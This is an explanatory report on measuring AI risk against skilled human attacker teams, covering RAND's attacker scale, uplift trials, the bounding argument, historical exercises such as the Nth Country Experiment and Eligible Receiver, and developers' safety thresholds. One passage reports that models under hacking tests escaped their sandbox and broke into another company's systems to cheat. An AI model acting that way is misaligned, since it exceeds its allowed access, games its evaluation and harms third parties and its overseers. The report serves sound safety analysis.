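# Skilled human teams as the reference adversary in AI threat modeling

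## What does it mean to measure AI risk against a human team?

People who assess AI risk often judge what an AI system could do by asking what a team of skilled humans could do. This team is the reference adversary, the attacker that analysts use as a standard when deciding how strong a defence must be or how much harm a model could cause. The method comes from computer security and national security. AI developers now apply it to hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that act without human direction.

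Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system could break into its network and copy its most valuable files. Its security staff may find that hard to answer directly, so they ask whether ten experienced hackers could do it with several months and a million dollars. The staff can make a fair guess because groups like that have attacked companies before. If the network would keep out the ten hackers, and the AI is no better at breaking in than they are, the network should keep out the AI too. This inference depends on conditions that are easy to overlook.

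The ten hackers come from a published scale of attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the same five.

| Category | Comparable group | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
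| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
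| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

OC3 also includes the disgruntled employee, who has far less money and skill than the ten hackers but already has access to the secrets. RAND grouped the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same. The scale describes humans who steal AI from the companies that develop it, so using it to assess an AI attacker extends it beyond its original purpose.

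### What a threat model contains

A reference adversary is one part of a threat model, which is a structured account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) how developers build threat models for hacking. They usually start with the worst outcomes, using past disasters such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017 to judge what is possible. They then lay out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from scouting the target to doing the damage, and write down what they assume about the attacker's tools and skills. Next they look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. AI help at a bottleneck can let an attack succeed that would otherwise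 have failed, but it adds little danger at a step everyone can already manage.

How much AI's help matters depends on who receives it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at a certain height. Each actor arrives with part of a ladder built from money, expertise, materials and access, and AI can add rungs. An explanation of uranium enrichment brings an ordinary person no closer to the gate in practice, because that person has no centrifuges or uranium, while a state with a civilian nuclear industry may be only a few rungs short.

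So the analyst has to say exactly who is on the ladder. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposed six attributes for doing so:

- how well the actor can run and modify AI models;
- what the actor already knows about the field in question;
- how the group is organised;
- what equipment and facilities it has;
- how much money it has, from under $1,000 to over $10 million;
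- how long it can keep going, from less than a day to more than six months.

RAND's scale combines such attributes into a single ranking, in which each category includes all the powers of the ones below it. Real groups' capabilities are more uneven. Zhang's example is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or equipment but a good deal of knowledge and patience, and no single RAND category fits it. The six attributes also reveal a gap in RAND's description of the ten hackers. It gives their number, profession, budget, time and infrastructure, but not how well they can use an AI model, which matters a great deal when assessing what they would do with one.

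The scheme is a proposal from a master's project, and its tiers are open to argument. The case for specifying the adversary is stronger than the case for any particular tier. A developer may let a model try a task five times or a hundred times and count one success as a pass. Zhang points out that the right number depends on how much time and money the assumed adversary has. Developers' published safety policies set official thresholds partly in terms of such actors, but often describe them with labels like "well-resourced" and leave the labels undefined.

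### Misuse, autonomy and uplift

The human team's role in the comparison depends on the kind of risk. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses an AI to cause harm. Here the team represents the people using the AI, and the analyst asks how much the AI adds to what they could do without it. Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI causes harm by acting on its own, towards ends that nobody gave it. In that case the team represents the AI itself.

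The word "autonomous" can make this distinction less clear. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers watch for two hacking abilities: helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and running an entire attack without human involvement. If a criminal started the second kind of attack with one instruction, it would still be misuse. Whether a case is one of autonomy risk depends on where the harmful aim came from. CSIS describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that would help them cheat. People had set the test, but the models themselves came up with the attack on Hugging Face as a way to score well.

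Uplift is how much better a person or team can reach a goal with the AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. If 20 out of 100 novices can complete a task with a search engine, and 30 out of 100 comparable novices can complete it with a search engine and an AI, the uplift is ten percentage points. Researchers usually measure uplift in a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without the AI. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or capable ones might pick the AI and make it seem more helpful than it is.

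Measured uplift always depends on what the comparison group may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials and found that some gave the comparison group only basic internet search, while others allowed it human experts or other software. The same AI would show a smaller uplift against the better-equipped group. Organizations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, for improvement from one model version to the next. The name "uplift study" also fits poorly because a trial can find no effect or a harmful one.

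Analysts disagree about whose uplift to measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, leaves out people with no technical training, who would fail even with a good model. It also leaves out skilled people, who could plan an attack without one, on the ground that their existing ability would inflate the measured effect. That reason is weak where a trial has a proper comparison group, since existing skill raises the scores in both groups. A better reason is that the framework is meant to determine whether a model enables people who posed no credible threat before. But this leaves out highly skilled and well-funded attackers, who, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, may gain less from the tools and still be able to do the most harm.

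### Three jobs for the same team

An analyst can use the ten hackers as a baseline, a yardstick or a tester. Each use supports a different conclusion, and much confusion comes from taking evidence gathered for one use and drawing the conclusion that belongs to another.

As a baseline, the hackers attack a copy of the company's network without the AI. Their result shows how much danger existed before the AI, but not how much the AI adds. To measure that, a comparable group attacks the same network with the AI's help. The difference between the two groups' results is the uplift.

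When a human team serves as a yardstick, the AI must work alone. The hackers and the AI attempt the same tasks, and the analyst compares their scores. A report that an AI "beat the experts" means little if the experts had only an hour and no internet connection. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Even a careful comparison measures only relative performance. An AI that scores below the hackers may still be able to break into the network if its defenses are weak enough.

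In security work, a red team is a group that attacks something and reports the weaknesses it finds. The target may be a network, a laboratory's procedures or an AI model's safeguards. One break-in proves that a way in exists, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not find one in the time it had. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes the same point about AI models in *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, which says that red-teaming can prove a weakness exists but that people often mistake it for a guarantee of safety. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a clean result can still be strong evidence where the failure in question would be fairly common.

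Suppose the ten hackers spend three months on the company's network and never get in. If a similar group later succeeded with an AI, an analyst using the hackers as a baseline would have evidence of uplift. The exercise is less useful as a yardstick for the AI's own ability, because an AI that also failed might be nearly as good as the hackers or hopeless. The company's security chief, who hired them as testers, has learned that the network has no hole that ten such people could find in three months, but nobody has yet learned whether an AI could get in.

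### The bounding argument

To reach that further conclusion, an analyst needs an argument that treats the team's ability as an upper bound on the AI's. It runs in three steps:

1. A capable human team tried to cause the harm and failed.
2. The AI is no more capable than the team.
3. Therefore the AI would fail too.

The hackers test the network in step 1 and are the standard the AI is compared with in step 2, so the same team, or one just as good, has to do both jobs. If elite hackers attack the network and fail, but the AI is only shown to score below a stronger team, the AI may still be better than the hackers who failed, and the conclusion does not follow.

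The "inability argument" is closely related, and *Safety Cases* (2024) presents it as one way to justify releasing a model. A red team thinks up strategies that could lead to catastrophe and designs smaller tasks to represent them. If the AI fails those tasks even after being trained for them, the developer concludes that it could not carry out the strategies. In the bounding argument, by contrast, humans attempt the tasks themselves. Both arguments require the humans to be at least as capable as whatever they stand in for. *Safety Cases* acknowledges that this is hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy.

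The bounding argument needs four premises, one of which is that the team was representative of the adversary in the threat model. Real terrorists and foreign intelligence officers do not volunteer for trials, so researchers use students, professionals or experts in the field. Paskov and colleagues warn that these stand-ins differ from real attackers in motives and constraints. A hired team must also stay within the law, so it is unlikely to actually try bribery, extortion or armed break-in, which RAND lists among the ways to steal an AI model.

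The team must also have made enough effort. An OC4 attacker can spend a year and up to $10 million on one target, while a consultant stops work when the contract ends. Readers often cannot check how much effort a team made. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers' reports on their models often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week.

The third premise is that the team's skills cover everything the AI can do. Step 2 is ambiguous on this point, because "no more capable" seems to describe overall ability, but a break-in needs only one route. An AI that is worse than the hackers at nine tasks out of ten could get in through the tenth. It might also use a method that no human would try. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through the objections to one detailed safety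 argument, lists this possibility as unresolved and offers no threshold to replace the human one. It describes the case for dropping the claim of inability and relying on safeguards that would restrain even a capable AI as strong.

Finally, the AI must get no more attempts than the team did. This condition may fail badly if, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests, the number of attacks comes to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are.

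A sponsor can make the team more representative and its effort more serious by hiring better hackers and paying them for longer. But no amount of spending on the human exercise can establish that the AI has no skill outside the team's range, or that it will try only once. The analyst needs other evidence for those claims because they depend on the AI and how people deploy it.

### Why analysts use human teams anyway

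Human teams are an appealing reference despite these demanding premises, partly because people can watch them work. An observer can see where the ten hackers got stuck, ask them why, and judge whether another week would have helped.

Human attackers also have a much longer track record than AI attackers. RAND listed 38 ways to steal an AI model and looked for a real attack on a digital system that had used each one. Where it found no public case, it kept a method only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them testified to cases that were still secret. RAND also cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which is some evidence of the scale of state operations.

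Officials also understand what ten professionals with a million dollars might do, while few of them understand a benchmark score as well. RAND wanted a common vocabulary so that policymakers could question companies about their security and follow the answers. It acknowledged that a single scale simplifies a complicated mix of funding, skill and access, but accepted this to get a rough comparison that people outside the field could use.

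These advantages are greatest at the bottom of the scale. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5. The most advanced groups often stay hidden in a network for years, and many of their operations never become public. RAND concluded that an estimate based only on detected attacks would understate the strongest human teams' abilities.

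## What did earlier exercises with human teams show about a threat?

Governments used human teams to judge threats for decades before anyone applied the method to AI. The bounding argument starts from a team that tried to cause a harm and failed, but in the most famous exercises the team succeeded. If a team succeeds, anyone at least as capable and well equipped could probably do the same. To apply that conclusion to a real adversary, the analyst needs a team no stronger than the adversary, whereas an argument from failure requires one at least as strong. If the team made only a half-hearted effort, its failure proves little, but its success is alarming.

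### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, and American analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of others would follow. In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, managers at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed American nuclear weapons, decided to find out how hard it would be for newcomers to design one. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the rules they set. The experiment would test whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with a modest effort and no classified information. The explosive had to be powerful enough that a small number of such weapons would noticeably change a small nation's foreign relations.

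David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics, began half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson came from atomic physics, Pipkorn from solid-state physics and Selden from research on liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken one, but recalled knowing nothing about explosives except that TNT was one.

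Dobson and Selden both knew in outline how a fission weapon works, and Dobson had taught himself some nuclear physics for his thesis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists therefore overstated the case when it introduced Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003) with the claim that "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge" had designed a working bomb. The three were also unusually able. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, reports that someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it. James Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the project's technical correspondence, suggested not. The laboratory chose its researchers strictly, and Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

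The physicists could use any unclassified publication. In an interview quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), Selden described going through a library subject by subject and stumbling across useful articles. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Senior laboratory staff ran computer calculations for them, searched the literature and supplied experimental results, but only in reply to specific written requests.

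Frank and the other managers insisted on communicating in writing because the three physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, where an expert's raised eyebrow could have given something away. Staff were never to volunteer help. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compares this to a New Englander who tells a tourist that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The physicists kept a list of possible leaks, which included a neighbour's odd paperweight and a colleague's remark about thermonuclear weapons. Isolation protected the experiment from leaks, but it also put the team at one disadvantage to a real national programme. As Frank noted, the physicists could not explain and defend their ideas in front of other experts.

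The exercise left out most of what makes a bomb hard to get. The rules allowed the physicists to assume that someone could make any material into any shape, and the managers excluded the production of nuclear material. According to an appendix to Frank's report, a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff.

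Dobson and Selden submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had chosen the harder of two known types of weapon, partly because it was the more interesting problem. They underestimated the remaining time throughout the project, and at one stage thought a final design was "a month or two" away. In April 1967 the laboratory tested the design on paper, and the overseeing committee served the physicists a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club". Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. A State Department notice reported to officials that three young physicists working part-time had achieved a workable design.

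The historian Alex Wellerstein doubted that the public record showed the experiment had succeeded. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he pointed out that censors had removed nearly everything in the summary report about whether the weapon would work. In the surviving fragments, two laboratory reviewers reported calculations that disagreed with the physicists' figures, and they thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Nobody in the report except the designers called the design credible, and Frank's remembered remark contained no number. Wellerstein's hunch was that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. He concluded that there was no proof of failure but also "no evidence that it was a success".

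A transcript of the team's briefing in the summer of 1968, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, weakens that conclusion. Frank told officials at the briefing that the experiment had been successful and that this fact was not secret. His judgement carries some weight because he had seen the full calculations. However, the censors removed nearly all the supporting detail, so an outsider still cannot tell whether the weapon would have exploded as predicted or with a fraction of the force. Wellerstein also warned that a design on paper is very far from a bomb, which holds in either case.

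The experiment's success is most convincing as evidence about effort. Three people working at a relaxed pace got a long way, and a determined government could put in far more. It is less clear whether the team was representative of such a government. A real Nth country could let its scientists talk freely to one another, but it might lack physicists of this quality or Livermore's computers. The two reviewers also wrote that a scientist may prefer the more appealing problem, while the government paying for the work may want quick results. The team covered only the design step of the threat model and none of the expensive steps.

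### Building a germ factory

About thirty years later, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, ran a biological exercise called Project BACUS to learn how hard and expensive it would be to set up a small germ factory with commercial equipment, and whether outsiders could detect it. The fullest public account is AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001). Working in an old recreation hall at the Nevada nuclear test site, the team made harmless bacteria as a stand-in for anthrax in two tests, in November 1999 and August 2000. The project cost $1.6 million. Linda Ritchie, an Army major and agency spokeswoman, said that someone like her with no technical background would find the work difficult, and that it required some knowledge of microbiology, electricity and production equipment.

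The public learned of the project only when *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed it in the *New York Times* along with other secret research. Ritchie would not say how many people had worked in the laboratory or whether the tests had produced any results. BACUS is decent evidence that a small production plant is cheap and that its parts are on open sale, but it is poor evidence about terrorists, because nobody outside the agency can compare the team with them. The staff also skipped the most dangerous parts of the task, which are obtaining a lethal strain, working with it and spreading it, and they did not have to fear the police.

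Specialists objected to the wider habit of judging terrorists by what American scientists could do. Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment*, argued that the US biodefence programme credited terrorists with advanced abilities they did not have and were unlikely to gain soon. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg, whose work the Carnegie Endowment (2006) summarised, saw "no justification" for attributing to real groups biological skills they lacked. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) describes earlier official assessments as concentrating on worst cases and paying little attention to actual adversaries. Tucker added that other countries may mistake secret exercises for weapons development and respond in kind.

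### What a real group managed

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo provides a real case to check such exercises against, because it tried to develop unconventional weapons. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and letters with the cult's former leaders. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties, and millions of dollars it was willing to spend on these weapons. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. Anyone judging the cult by its money, people and degrees would have rated it a serious biological threat.

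Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Between 1990 and 1993, members released large amounts of what they believed to be biological weapons from trucks and a rooftop, and the authorities did not realise this for years. One member fell into a tank of the supposed poison and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. Another member said that a sprayer "spouted like a whale". The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

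Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, judges that the cult most likely never obtained a harmful strain, and that if it had, it would probably have failed at later steps anyway. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, attributed much of the failure to a lack of practical skill. He said in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", and the cult's lead biologist was a specialist in viruses. This skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Researchers now dispute how much of it an AI can supply. The cult also hindered its own work, as leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara and fear of the police led it to shelve its programmes several times.

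In BACUS, an American government team made harmless bacteria for $1.6 million, while Aum, a cult with millions of dollars, could not make a working biological weapon. The Americans had the easier task, but even allowing for that, you could not have predicted these results from budget and number of people, the easiest attributes to put on a scale of attackers. The results depended on whether the group had exactly the right experience and ran its work competently.

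Two premises of the bounding argument hold unusually well here, because Aum was a real adversary and kept trying for years. The premise about skills fails, because the cult's scientists had gaps in the very field they were working in. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about a group without those gaps, or about an AI that might fill them. Bleek attributes the outcome as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task and warns that a later group may be less inept. Aum did better with chemistry. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News, whose report on the Danzig study stressed the cult's persistence through trial and error.

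### Attacking real defences

Eligible Receiver, a US military exercise in June 1997, tested whether people could break into something, whereas the cases above tested whether they could make something. A few dozen hackers from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to pressure Washington into changing its policies. They could use only publicly available tools, and most participants had no warning, according to *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015).

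The hackers got into the National Military Command Center on the first day and found many systems with weak passwords or none, according to SC Magazine, which cites a history by the journalist Fred Kaplan. They then disrupted military command and control. Keith Abernethy, who chose the team's targets, said that the defenders were on the run by the third day and that the attackers had used only about 30% of what they could have (quoted in Martelle, 2018, *Eligible Receiver 97*). One of the agencies they attacked took months to fully restore its systems. The shock led the Defense Department to create its first joint cyber command in December 1998.

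The attackers' success was more worrying because they had held back so much effort. The exercise's weakness was again that the team might not resemble the adversary. The organisers could take away the NSA's classified tools but not its hackers' skill, and Iran or Cuba might have had nobody as good. A real intrusion in early 1998, which the military named Solar Sunrise, resolved part of that doubt. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in their briefing slides that it had confirmed Eligible Receiver's findings, including the lack of an effective warning system. The intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli hacker, so getting into military computers did not require the NSA's skill, although the teenagers never attempted the wider disruption that the NSA team had caused.

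The real intrusions showed how weak the military's networks were, but officials drew a broader conclusion than the exercise could support. John Hamre, then deputy defense secretary, declared America's infrastructure "wide open to disruption", and a spokesman mentioned the power grid in particular. According to Security Magazine, the attack on the power grids and emergency telephone lines of eight cities was a tabletop game. The electricity companies took no part, and the scenario simply assumed that the grid was weak. Some accounts still wrongly describe the team as having broken into civilian networks.

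Later exercises could mislead in the opposite direction. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, told Sobczak that when the attackers shut down a large military exercise too quickly, the organisers often restart it with the attackers restrained. This is reasonable because the troops have other things to practise, but someone who reads only the final report may conclude that the forces can operate under cyberattack, even though the attackers won the first round. A restrained team's failure cannot support the first step of a bounding argument.

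### The attacker as a rule

Nuclear regulators define the attacker in advance in a design basis threat, which describes the adversary that a site must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version covers well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. It also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattack. The commission keeps the number of attackers and other details secret. At least once every three years, a mock force using laser equipment instead of live ammunition attacks each nuclear power plant and tries to reach the equipment whose loss would damage the reactor. The plant's guards try to stop it.

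This arrangement is very practical because the plant's owner knows what to prepare for, the mock force knows what it may use, and an inspector can say afterwards whether the defence held. The team is representative for the purpose of the rule because the regulator has defined the adversary that way, but real attackers may not match the definition. Before September 2001, the American rule reportedly assumed three attackers and an insider, while nineteen men carried out the September 11 attacks.

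Cost also affects how the threat is defined. American plant owners do not have to defend against an attack by an enemy state, because that is the government's job. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the commission had revised the threat after 2001. It found that some changes appeared to be based on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against rather than on the terrorist threat itself. Such a limit may be a sensible way to divide responsibility, but it becomes dangerous when someone later reads it as an estimate of the worst that could happen.

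The mock attacks have also had problems with realism. The GAO reported in 2003 that plants had put more guards on duty for exercises than on a normal day, and that some mock attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. A plant that passed such a test had shown that it could stop a weaker opponent than the rule described, using more guards than it normally had.

### Thinking like the adversary

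A team can have the right skills and budget and still behave differently from the adversary because its goals are different. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let panels of outside experts, who became known as Team B, study the agency's secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces and write estimates that competed with its own analysts'. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, dealt with Soviet aims. Its members accused the CIA's analysts of mirror-imaging, the error of assuming that an adversary thinks as the analyst does. They believed that Soviet leaders wanted the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the analysts had wrongly attributed to them an American belief in mutual deterrence.

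Later evidence did not support several of the panel's estimates. The panel suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 of a new bomber, the Backfire, by early 1984, but the actual number was about half that. Its members found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and took this as a hint that one might already be in secret use. In 1989 a CIA review concluded that even the agency's own estimates between 1974 and 1986, which Team B's supporters had thought too mild, had repeatedly overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. Pipes continued to defend the panel on its main subject, Soviet doctrine, which is a dispute that bomber counts cannot settle.

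Team B is a poor test of the bounding argument because its members criticised an estimate and never tried to do anything a Soviet planner would have had to do. It does test the premise of representativeness, but it fell short there because the organisers had picked people known for a gloomier view of the Soviet threat. Their disagreement with the CIA was therefore partly a result of how they were chosen. The submarine example points to a deeper fault, which is that once analysts count missing evidence as a sign of a hidden ability, no failed test can lower their estimate of the threat.

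Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, gave the standard account of mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts who lack information about the other side fill the gap with what their own country would do. India's nuclear tests of 1998 surprised American intelligence, and in an official review Admiral David Jeremiah blamed an assumption that everyone thinks like Americans. Tucker applies the same idea to technology, where a biodefence scientist may assume that a terrorist would approach a technical problem as the scientist would. Aum's members looked into earthquake machines and plasma guns that could turn people into atoms. A red team of sensible American biologists would not have thought of those, and would probably have overrated the cult's laboratory work by assuming its members worked as they did.

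Intelligence agencies developed "red hat" analysis as a partial remedy for the assumption that an adversary thinks like the analyst. In a red hat exercise, analysts try to see a situation as the adversary sees it, rather than attack something as a red team does. They list what the adversary knows, fears and wants, and who it has to please. Then they write down, often in the first person, what it would do next. The exercise works best with people who know the adversary's language, history and habits, because without them the analysts only imagine what they themselves would do in the adversary's position. Nobody has that kind of inside knowledge of an AI model, so an analyst who tries to picture its attack has little to correct the assumption that it would act like a human hacker.

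## How do AI developers and lawmakers write human teams into their rules?

American nuclear plants work from a written description of the attacker they must be able to stop. Leading AI developers similarly describe people in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will handle their models' most dangerous abilities. Each framework sets capability thresholds at which the company should strengthen its safeguards. Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons usually name a kind of person or team that might use the model, and the model crosses the threshold when it could give such a user enough help to cause a disaster.

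### Novices, experts and teams

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which excludes complete beginners. A model reaches Critical when it can enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can make a biological threat from start to finish with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what those safeguards should be.

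Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, divides the risk in much the same way. Its lower threshold concerns "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its higher threshold concerns "a well-resourced team" trying to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the higher threshold if the team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

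Other companies describe their users differently. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the level for chemical and biological weapons concerned people with low to medium resources. The company added Tracked Capability Levels in some fields in April 2026. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework sorted people by skill, and its first biological threshold covered those with low or moderate skill. A wealthy group with no trained scientists would fit Meta's description but perhaps not DeepMind's.

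OpenAI and Anthropic also compare each model with tools from a fixed date. OpenAI measures a novice's gain over the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic imagines a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each new model with the previous one, find a small gain every time, and never notice how large the total gain had become.

### How Anthropic's team changed

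The more capable user in Anthropic's policy used to be a government. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for new weapons again in May, to match more closely the threat it was worried about.

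The team in the current version does not have to belong to a state. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top international universities. Anthropic says it wants to describe teams that real threat actors could plausibly assemble. Far more groups could fit this description than could run a state weapons programme, so more groups could do harm with a model that crosses the new threshold. The new wording is also clearer for testers, who can ask whether the model is a good enough replacement for a specialist the team failed to hire, instead of estimating how much faster a state would work.

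However, the footnote describes the team by its money and degrees, which also made Aum Shinrikyo look more capable than it was. A real group that fits the description might still bungle the work. Overestimating the team is a fairly harmless mistake when setting a safety threshold, because an assessor who assumes a competent team will expect the model to become dangerous sooner.

### One model and two thresholds

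GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, crossed the company's biological threshold for novices but not the one for experts. OpenAI believes novices struggle mainly with laboratory skill, including tacit knowledge and working out why an experiment failed. Experts can already do much of that, so to cross their threshold a model has to offer something rarer, such as help designing a new pathogen.

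OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives the results of four tests for each threshold. Astra refused some questions in the High tests, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. The Critical scores below are the best results from Astra or a version of it trained not to refuse.

| Threshold | Test | Warning mark | Source of the mark | Score |
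|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | Strong performers among 36 virologists | 63% |
| High | Correcting published laboratory protocols | 54% | Strong performers among 19 scientists with PhDs | 45% |
| High | Questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 90% |
| High | Correcting unpublished protocols | 36% | Strong performers among 12 scientists with PhDs | 63% |
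| Critical | Predicting how well virus shells assemble | 0.60 | Expert guidance | 0.53 |
| Critical | Predicting the effects of protein mutations | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.40 |
| Critical | Predicting which animal cells bat coronaviruses enter | 0.75 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 0.45 |
| Critical | Predicting how a virus and its host's DNA evolve | 9.40 (lower is better) | A statistical baseline, discussion and the same survey | 12.58 |

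Astra passed three of the four marks for High and none for Critical, but the High result is less clear than it looks in the table. Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. Without that adjustment, it scored 63%. OpenAI also thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be useful. It treats the model as High as a precaution and accepts that further laboratory studies with people could change that classification.

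The lower threshold is about novices, but the tests compare Astra with experts, because OpenAI reasons that a model that troubleshoots like an expert could help a novice as an expert would. For the higher threshold, OpenAI reports no human scores. It asked specialists what result would be worrying, and it concedes for three of the four tests that setting a mark "is difficult". Astra's low scores are good evidence that it does those particular prediction tasks poorly, but weaker evidence about what an expert could achieve with its help, because no expert worked with the model in those tests.

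### Hacking rules without a hacker

The hacking thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't refer to a human user. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It reaches Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI measures the model against defences, so it doesn't have to choose a representative team of hackers, but it still has to decide what counts as hardened and how many systems are "many".

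OpenAI had to make that decision about Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI cited expert assessments and its own tests from the previous few days, which showed large advances in coding and hacking, but it published no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also rewriting the framework, and that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

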